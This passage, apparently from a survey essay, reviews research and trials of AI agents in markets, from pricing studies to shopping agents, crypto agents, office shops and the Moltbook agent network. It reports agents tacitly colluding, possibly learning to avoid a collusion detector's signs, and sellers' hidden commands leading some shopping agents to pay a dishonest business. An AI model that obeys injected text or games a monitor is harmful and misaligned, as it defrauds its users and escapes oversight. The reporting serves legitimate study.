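Sellers that undercut such passive rivals did well. In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had an index of 0.92, higher than markets with either model alone, while markets with one seller of each model averaged 0.02. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling in most runs.

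### What sellers can see

The information that sellers receive is also part of a market's design. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) started with agents that saw every past price, including their rival's, and charged close to the monopoly price. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary roughly halved the agents' markup over the competitive price. When the researchers did both, and also had agents assign probabilities to a range of prices and revise them only every 50 rounds, 13% of the markup remained. Changing only the form of the agents' answers made no difference. The researchers ran each version five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of the effects are rough.

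Hiding prices from only one seller may not help customers. In a different market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, the researchers paired an agent that couldn't see its rival's price with one that could. The agent with full information kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. Prices averaged about 0.26, well above the competitive level but below the maximum of 0.36, which they reached when both agents could see each other's prices. Each result comes from a single run.

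### Dividing a market, and fining those who do

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms make two goods, each with the price

price = 100 − total quantity / 2

One firm makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm has the reverse costs. We can use these figures to calculate what the firms gain if each stops making the good that costs it more to produce.

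| | Competition in both goods | Each firm makes only its cheaper good |
|---|---|---|
| Total quantity of each good | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

The agents divided the market without communicating. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one good, and the benefit to consumers was 27% lower than under competition. Many of the six models divided the market, but only a few restricted production enough to harm consumers, so harm to consumers varied more between models than market division did.

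The agents never returned to a good they had given up, although a firm that did could have earned about 200 extra in that round. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents stayed out to avoid retaliation. But the agents may simply have stuck with a profitable routine, as Lee's sellers seem to have done. Researchers could test this by forcing one firm to re-enter and recording how the other responds.

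In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of market to test ways of preventing division. They compared markets with no rule, with a ban written in the prompt, and with public rules enforced by software. The software looks for signs of division. It first warns a firm, then fines it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspends it. Firms can earn their way back to good standing. Each condition had 90 runs, using three models and the three possible pairs of them. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

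| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all three models and all three pairs, one of the clearest effects of rules in these studies. The effect of the written ban depended on the model. It lowered Grok 4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

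A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if

probability of the penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In our example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round, and a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630. To be deterred, firms would therefore have to be fined at least 56% of the time they divide the market. In practice, the threat alone was rarely enough, and the software took action against firms in 81 of the 90 runs.

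Agents under the enforced rules also received information that agents under the written ban didn't. Every round, a notice listed what the software was monitoring, their status and how to recover it. Testing the notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the penalties. The collusion score also uses much the same measures as the software's detector, so agents could have learned to avoid those particular signs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

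### Selection by bankruptcy

A market can also change a population by driving some agents out. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a market in which the population can adapt only in this way. Its 20 agents all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. In each of 25 rounds, they all get the same problem, which involves multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. They start with 1,000 units of money and earn 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

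In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units, so an agent has to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each token the agent writes costs one unit, so it loses money if it writes more than 100 tokens per problem.

An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the market. To replace it, the software picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random and has the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". New agents therefore inherit altered prompts, while bankruptcy and the choice of parent provide selection. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrites the prompts is given the payment rules. The agents also have no memory or feedback, so they can't adapt deliberately. In a neutral version without money, two randomly chosen agents leave each round, and the offspring of randomly chosen parents replace them.

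| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Each figure averages ten runs. Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, though not by a statistically significant amount. Rewriting a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate, which could account for about half of the improvement under fines. Accuracy fell under token charges despite this tendency, which is stronger evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving prompt descended from the same founder. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator", while prompts under fines included instructions to double-check work.

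Agents in the Energy Society could see what their tokens cost, but individual agents wrote about as much when the price went up. The population as a whole still economised, because agents with wordy prompts went bankrupt.

Accuracy collapsed because the market paid for answers without checking them, and because this model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. A model that could do the sums without written steps might have used fewer tokens without becoming less accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model, so we can't attribute the size of the collapse to the payment rule alone.

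### Shopping agents and the first offer

In the markets so far, agents mostly traded numbers. Magentic Marketplace, a simulation from Microsoft, has agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave each buying agent a customer's request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's benefit is

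utility = value × fit − price

Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a cheap meal at the wrong restaurant counts as a loss. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for all customers.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it in some tests. In the test where GPT-4.1 compared offers most, it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices or products. The harm to customers depends on how much better the later offers are.

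A preference that appears in every model could still come from the market's rules, which let an agent pay as soon as an offer arrives. The researchers didn't test a version that holds all offers until a deadline and then shows them together, as a call market does. Such a version would remove the advantage of speed, though agents might then favour whichever offer the software listed first.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first.

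Sellers could manipulate only some models. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands to a business's description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the most forceful commands. The commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to fool.

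## What changes when the traders and the money are real?

In the simulated markets, researchers decided what each item was worth and who could trade it. On Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, strangers decided both. Later trials were more restricted. In one, only agents could trade, using real money, and in others, agents bought and sold among office workers. Comparing them helps separate the effect of real money from the effect of real people.

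### How an agent paid its way

Each Spore.fun agent had a memory, an account on X and its own cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet's keys stayed inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The developers could still stop any agent with a switch.

A new agent began by issuing a token on Pump.fun, a website for launching memecoins, which earn nothing and so are worth only what the next buyer will pay. The agent promoted its token on X and used the token's treasury to rent computing power. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent, SPORE, wrote between January and April 2025, or about 140 a day. Nearly 95% were replies to other accounts.

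An agent's right to reproduce depended on its token's valuation:

valuation = latest price of one token × number of tokens

If there are a billion tokens and the last buyer paid $0.0005 for each, the valuation is $500,000, even if that buyer spent only $20. When an agent's token reached that valuation, the software copied the agent's settings, randomly changed some of them, such as how often it posted, and started one or more child agents with their own wallets and tokens. An agent that didn't reach the valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

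Hu and Rong write that a dead agent's money went into a common fund, but Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025), in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, write that it went back to the parent. Chaffer and colleagues also report that people who held the parent's token voted on the children's characteristics, so people had a say in the breeding from the start.

### What decided which agents survived?

Of SPORE's thirteen recorded descendants, two were in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen had died. SPORE, the only agent that had inherited nothing, was still running, with a token valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet. Hu and Rong don't compare the settings of agents that reproduced with those of agents that didn't, so there is no evidence that inherited traits affected survival.

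Hype clearly drew money to ADAM and EVE, the tokens of the first two child agents. Traders put large sums into both tokens almost as soon as they existed, before either agent had done much to earn the money. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" at the time. Solana Compass' *Spore* (2026) reports that the developers had also given both tokens to existing SPORE holders, so the children started with an audience.

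The attention also attracted hostile traders known as snipers, many of them automated. A token on Pump.fun is cheapest at launch, and its price rises as people buy. Snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and immediately bought up the first supply. This left ordinary buyers with little to buy and the new agent without a working market.

The developers changed the launch procedure twice in about three months. Their first fix spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair to them. In the second, the agent created candidates one after another, dropped any with suspicious early buying and announced a token only once its trading looked normal. Hu and Rong compare this to an arms race between predators and prey, but people wrote the defences and the agents themselves didn't adapt.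 Tong's launch essay, which ChainCatcher published in translation, had promised agents that would reproduce "completely free from human intervention".

Snipers were a problem for other projects too. Virtuals, another platform for agents' tokens, set aside tokens worth $12 million to fight them, according to the engineering firm Nethermind. An agent that raises money through public token launches should probably expect snipers.

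Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but SPORE was still running months later, and Solana Compass lists it as the only member of Generation 1. The numbers in this passage probably refer to versions of the launch procedure, since the next sentences describe a "Generation 2 patch" and a "Generation 3 solution". If so, snipers ruined the first attempts to launch tokens for SPORE's children while SPORE itself kept running. The paper doesn't count the failed attempts, so the thirteen recorded descendants may be only the ones whose launches succeeded.

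People could also interfere with an agent without buying anything. Replies and mentions on X went into the agent's memory and influenced its later posts. Some users exploited this by repeating an insult until the agent started using it too. Simulations rarely include an audience that disrupts the agents for fun.

Spore.fun looked abandoned by 18 October 2026, though it never announced that it was closing. Solana Compass found that SPORE had last posted on 24 January 2026, that the site's counters of living and breeding agents were blank, and that the token had lost more than 99% of its peak value. There is no sign of any generation after the fifth.

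### Did Adam and Eve grow apart?

Adam and Eve, the agents behind the first two child tokens, ran on identical code. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA", meaning traits suggested by people, to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. The two agents had been running separately for about two weeks. Hu and Rong attribute the disagreement to the agents' different memories and call it a form of cultural speciation.

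Identical agents can also disagree by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If each agent accepts a proposal with probability p, two independent copies give different answers with probability

2p(1 − p)

If two identical agents each independently take an action with probability p, the chance that only one of them takes it is 50% when p is 0.5 and 32% when p is 0.8. One disagreement between two agents is therefore weak evidence that experience changed either of them.

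The agents differed in name as well as memory. Solana Compass reports that Tong had introduced them as the platform's "paternal and maternal AI roles". Like "bad_troll" in the public TerraLingua world, the names "Adam" and "Eve" may have worked as instructions, since a model trained on human text would have many associations with them. A better test would copy Adam's memory into ten new agents and Eve's into ten others, give them all the same name and ask each about the proposal. If the two groups answered differently, memory would be the cause, though further tests would be needed to find out which messages mattered.

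The split had lasting consequences because Tong turned the two posts into policy. The plan was for Adam's descendants to launch without protection from snipers, and for Eve's to accept people's suggestions, limit how much each person could contribute and reserve part of their funds for running costs. The agents' posts may have suggested these rules, but a person wrote them down. We can't tell which set of rules worked better, because no descendant on either side was still alive in May 2025.

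### Real money without outside traders

DX Terminal Pro kept real money but excluded the snipers. The trial ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. People put cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent controlled the trading in each one. The agents could trade twelve memecoins created for the event. Outsiders couldn't trade these coins during the trial, but the last surviving one was to open to the public at the end, according to AAP's *DXRG Launches First Onchain Agentic Market*.

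The company behind the trial, DX Research Group, published two papers on it. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model, and each had to buy, sell or wait about every five minutes. Owners could write a strategy, set five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, pause the agent or withdraw unspent money, but they couldn't pick individual trades. At intervals, the software eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders.

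Most owners lost money. The follow-up paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), reports that the median account ended with 49% of its starting value and that 16.2% of accounts made a profit. But owners as a group withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so either some accounts must have done far better than the median or the largest ones must have lost a much smaller share of their value.

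Fees could account for much of the loss. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that put its whole balance into a token and sold it at the same price would keep

0.977² = 95.5%

of its money. Fifteen such round trips would cost it half. The agents averaged about 86 recorded actions each, though many trades involved only part of the balance.

The agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. They couldn't send one another messages, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume that the others saw next. Barton and colleagues compare this to human speculation but acknowledge that the shared model and prompt probably made the crowding stronger. They have no baseline without interaction, so we don't know how many agents would have bought FEET anyway. Replaying the same hour with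 other agents' purchases removed from the data would help answer this.

Some of the other evidence for herding is weaker than it looks.

- **Sell cascades.** The researchers counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. If the roughly 300,000 actions were all trades, evenly spread and half of them sales, each token would have about four sales every ten minutes. A token three times as popular as the average would regularly pass ten without anyone imitating anyone.
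- **Similar portfolios.** The overlap between two accounts (tokens that both hold, divided by tokens that either holds) rose from 0.30 to 0.47 on average. But the number of tokens was shrinking. If agents chose four tokens at random, the average overlap would be about 0.22 with twelve to choose from and 0.36 with eight.

A second group of agents may help explain the crowding. The company ran them from June 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices, and their prompts listed the three tradable assets that had risen most. Agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar except that it was not on the list. Thousands of agents may therefore make the same trades because they read the same short list, without following one another.

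These later agents lost money too. In one week, 15% of them came out ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders. The humans came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have excluded people who had already lost everything and left. DX Terminal Pro's predecessor, which had 36,651 agents and only play money, also had sudden rushes into a few tokens. Neither crowding nor losses seem to depend on the money being real.

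The owners' instructions may have mattered more. Owners who specified when to sell or which settings to change made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. Barton and colleagues stress that nobody assigned these instructions at random. People who write precise instructions may also choose better strategies or know when to withdraw.

### Agents that haggle for colleagues

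In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. A model first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. After that, the employees couldn't intervene. For one week in December 2025, the agents posted listings and bargained on Slack, the company's chat system, with $100 each to spend.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

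Participants did better with Opus than with Haiku. Opus made about two more deals per person, and on average it sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

People hardly seemed to notice the difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as equally fair, and of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 34% of the time. But with so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Haiku was also used only in the markets that weren't real, so nobody bore the consequences of a bad deal it had made.

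Participants also wanted things that economists don't usually build into simulated buyers. One asked for an agent that bargained like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout. Another let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. None of this could happen in Chupilkin's markets, where each buyer is defined only by how much one unit is worth to it.

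The short interviews also left gaps. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. This might count as a good trade by the measures in Chupilkin's markets, because the price was no more than the buyer had said he would pay.

### Customers who test the shopkeeper

Project Deal's participants had little reason to trick their colleagues' agents. Employees of the same company, Anthropic, behaved very differently in its *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent called Claudius ran a small office shop for about a month. Claudius was based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could find suppliers, set prices and talk to customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge.

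Claudius lost money. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, it announced that it would end the codes, but it brought them back within days. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid after one employee asked for a cube as a joke and others made the same request.

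Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a larger business with newer models, better tools, and machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now worked with two other agents. One designed merchandise, and the other, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, set targets and approved financial decisions. Weekly losses became rare.

The chief executive probably helped little. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic suggests they shared blind spots. They also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The merchandise agent was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job.

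Anthropic gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But the company changed many things at once, and after months of pressing Claudius for bargains, employees had begun to tire of doing so. Some of the improvement may have come from easier customers.

People who kept testing the agents found new approaches. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash both agreed, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, employees persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted the same way. Claudius then announced that a human employee was now the chief executive, and the project's staff had to step in.

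Anthropic later lent the system to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where people weren't yet bored with it. Journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Because the newsroom tried the setups from both phases, these giveaways don't show how much harder the second one was to manipulate. They do suggest that the office's profits depended partly on who was shopping there.

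Andon Labs has since put single agents in charge of larger businesses, where mistakes affect people who never volunteered to test an AI. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that the agent running a Stockholm café took $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Some of the spending covered set-up costs, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the model's input. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that another agent, in San Francisco, dismissed a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that the agent had forgotten the policy it had written itself.

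### When nobody comes to buy

The agents in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had to find their own customers, unlike the office shop, whose customers were a few steps away. Starting on 30 November 2026, three models each ran five online businesses for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business began with $1,000, a bank account and the ability to take payments. The rules banned human help and unsolicited sales messages.

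| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Claude Fable 5.2 found nearly all the customers but lost more than twice as much. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, so ranking by profit over that period mainly favors cautious agents.

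Twelve sales are too few to compare the models' business sense. But the agents had to guess what strangers might want, a problem that the simulated markets left out. In Magentic Marketplace, customers arrived with a request. Here, most of the businesses never sold anything.

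## What happened on a social network built for agents?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and unlike Andon Labs' online businesses, its agents had an audience as soon as they arrived. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculate that about 90% of posts in the week before 5 February received a comment. Other agents commented because their instructions told them to look for posts and reply. Moltbook's records are public, so several research teams could study whether the agents influenced one another and how many were acting on their own.

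### How an agent took part

Owners connected their OpenClaw agents to Moltbook by installing it as a skill, a text file that explains a service to an agent. The file included an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's timed checklist. Each time the checklist ran, the agent fetched the platform's instruction file and followed its steps, such as reading the feed and deciding whether to comment or post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies that the interval between checks was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. Agents earned nothing for taking part, but the instructions encouraged them to "be the friend who shows up".

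Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, which they can also create. They can follow one another, comment on posts, reply to comments and vote posts up or down. Votes add to the author's "karma" and give the post a score, which the feed can use for ranking. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) points out that Reddit works in the same way, which makes the two sites easy to compare.

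An agent's owner writes its private files, chooses its model and tools, and can order it to post at any time. The owner also has the access key that identifies the agent to the site, so they can post in its name by hand or with an ordinary script. The public record doesn't show whether a Moltbook post came from an agent acting on its timer, an agent carrying out an order, a program without a language model, or a person.

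### From a launch boom to a slow decline

On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook, Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*. The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta did not disclose the price, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

Moltbook is much quieter than it was at launch. De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October, about 12% of the 1.5 million that the company said had registered. The number active in a single week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. By early October, the site was getting roughly 10,000 posts a day but only a few dozen new agents.

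Many agents left quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times by 9 March had been silent for more than two days. That is a longer break for these agents than it would be for a person, because these agents had instructions to check the site every half hour.

Most research covers the site's first few weeks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents wrote about and who replied to whom. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents changed one another. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tried to identify agents that people were steering. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets to study norms, rewards and emotions. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) followed the site until the end of July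 and compared it with Reddit.

| Study | Data up to (2026) | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | 122,438 | Not given | Not given |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | 290,251 | 1.8 million | 38,830 that posted |
| Ning Li | 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 1.0 million | 3.2 million | 148,335 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 120,811 that posted |
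| *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | 31 July | 3.3 million | 17.7 million | Not given |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | 184,909 |

These datasets overlap, but their post counts are inconsistent. Ning Li's collection, described as exhaustive, contains fewer posts for two weeks than Feng and colleagues record for 9 February alone. About 96% of that day's posts were short, machine-readable commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency token. Such commands make up 57% of all posts in MoltNet, so a statistic about the average post may mostly describe them.

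Spam affects the comments too. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with replies. Those posts made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

### How the site compares with human forums

Li, Ma and colleagues sorted the titles of early posts into 150 clusters and grouped these into six themes: agents' identity and consciousness, tools, markets, community coordination, security, and helping people. The tone was mostly neutral, with positive emotion mainly in greetings and introductions. A November study, *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), found that Moltbook comments averaged 68 words, twice as long as the comments people wrote on Reddit. It also found that people responded to particular situations, whereas agents often turned the same broad subjects into discussions of AI identity. The posts on the two sites were different,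 which may explain some of this contrast.

Attention on Moltbook behaves much as it does among people. The number of comments per post is heavy-tailed both on Moltbook and on human social networks. De Marzo and colleagues also measured the percentage growth in a post's comment count every half hour. This growth rate is roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, as an earlier study had found on Twitter. With their fitted exponent of −1.23, the rate for a ten-hour-old post is about 17 times lower than for a one-hour-old post.

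They suggest that agents produce these patterns by following majorities and favouring popular content, but the feed's ranking could also be responsible.

Similar statistics can also have different causes. In human discussions, threads with long reply chains tend to be narrow for their size. Moltbook has almost exactly the same relationship, but there it arises because reply chains hardly get longer as a discussion grows. In threads with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically has three levels, however many agents join in.

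Other measures differ clearly from those on human platforms. The human figures in the table come from earlier studies cited by De Marzo et al. and Zerhoudi et al.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in upvotes when comments increase tenfold | About 6 times | About 10 times (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes | 0.3–0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |
| Threads in which the post's author comments | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
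| Links between agents or users that run both ways | 1.1–3.3% | 22% (Twitter), 30–60% (Reddit) |

De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for the slow growth of upvotes, including hidden downvotes and the author's reputation, and rejected them all. Zerhoudi and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that until March the checklist told agents to consider commenting but had no step for upvoting. This could explain why votes are scarce, but if agents were just less likely to vote on every post, upvotes would still increase tenfold when comments did. The cause of the slow growth remains unknown.

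Agents rarely returned each other's comments, but they did so far more often than chance would predict. In Ning Li's network of 22,620 agents and 68,207 links, 1.09% of the links run both ways, roughly 80 times the share expected if links were random (about 0.013%). The true share is probably higher, because the dataset includes only 12% of the comments from that period and misses many replies. The larger collections of Feng and colleagues and Zerhoudi and colleagues give 2.9% and 3.3%. Even these shares are far below human levels, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* finds the same contrast with Reddit in data up to July.

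What agents wrote had little to do with their communities or personal profiles. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a broad mixture of topics in 92.5% of the 863 communities with enough posts to analyse. The travel community had no posts about travel. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their own profile descriptions and with those of randomly chosen agents. They set a similarity threshold that only 5% of random pairings exceeded, and 5.8% of posts exceeded it when paired with their own author's description.

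### Did the agents change one another?

Li, Li and Zhou looked for socialisation, a lasting change in an agent caused by contact with others. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the meaning of its posts in the first and second halves of its posting history. Most agents changed only modestly, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it.

They then tested whether votes influenced what an agent wrote next. They took ten consecutive posts, separated the most and least popular 30%, and measured how far the agent's next ten posts moved relative to each group:

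net progress = increase in distance from unpopular posts − increase in distance from popular posts

If the next posts are 0.02 farther from the unpopular ones and 0.05 closer to the popular ones, net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. Average net progress on Moltbook was about zero, and shuffling the votes within each set of ten gave almost the same results. Commenting on a post had no visible effect either. An agent's next 20 posts were no more similar to that post than its previous 20 had been.

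This is good evidence against a strong, general effect of votes and comments on what agents write about. But the data cover less than two weeks, and the comment test includes only agents with at least 40 posts. The average author had written about seven, so the test leaves out nearly all ordinary agents, and many of the unusually prolific ones it includes may be simple scripts. More than half of the site's posts received no upvotes, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so many agents had little feedback to learn from. An agent could also learn manners or adopt a rule without changing what it writes about.

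The researchers also wrote 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 of these posts received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which differed from one another. The lack of comments is weak evidence that the agents lack a shared culture, because only about 32% of all posts received a comment in the week after 5 February.

Other researchers think that agents do enforce norms. Some of the evidence comes from *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, in which Manik and Wang (2026) studied posts that tell other agents to do something. About 18% of the 39,026 posts they examined contained such language, and these posts were more likely than others to attract warnings about unsafe behaviour, a pattern they call selective social regulation. They used the Moltbook Observatory Archive, a dataset that Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper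 of the same name and built by repeatedly downloading public activity without posting anything themselves.

Feng and colleagues searched for posts discussing the token commands in 160 communities whose descriptions had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Of the 886 posts they found, 305 were complaints, including one that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents also complained in communities where the commands had never appeared.

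| | Li, Li and Zhou | Manik and Wang | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Launch to 8 February | 39,026 posts; published in February | 27 January to 28 February |
| What they measured | Changes in the content of an agent's later posts | Warnings in replies to instructions | Complaints about token commands |
| Compared with | Shuffled votes and randomly chosen posts | Replies to other posts | Communities that the commands had not reached |

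These results are compatible because agents can object to a post without changing anyone's later behaviour. A model trained to be a helpful assistant would probably warn against a dangerous command even if it had never visited Moltbook, and it might well object to spam too. Researchers could test whether the community had created a norm by showing the same posts to new agents and to agents with months of Moltbook history in their memory. They would also need to check whether agents that received complaints behaved differently afterwards.

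Feng and colleagues also report that 130 of 189 communities had at least one recognisable norm. A language model judged this from the ten posts closest to the centre of each cluster. Posts selected this way are bound to be similar, so they could easily look like a convention even in a disorganised community.

Their evidence that rewards change agents has a similar problem. They divide the number of posts an agent wrote after its most upvoted post by its total number of posts, and take a result above 50% as a sign that the reward made it more active. The average falls from about 60% for the agents with the most karma to about 35% for those in the middle. But if votes had no effect and the most popular post were equally likely to fall anywhere in an agent's history of n posts, the expected share would be

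(n − 1) / 2n

This figure is 33% for an agent with three posts and almost 50% for one with a hundred, so the difference between agents with much and little karma could largely reflect how often they posted. Posts from the launch were also more likely to attract votes, so an active agent's most popular post would tend to come before most of its other posts.

After their most popular post, 71% of the agents studied wrote posts that were less similar to their profile descriptions. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the reward, but they also found that agents' content generally drifted from their descriptions over time. Shuffling the votes, as Li, Li and Zhou did, would help separate the effect of the reward from that general drift.

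### What the platform's instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of the platform's instruction files and compared activity before and after each. They conclude that strict limits work immediately, while general advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist.

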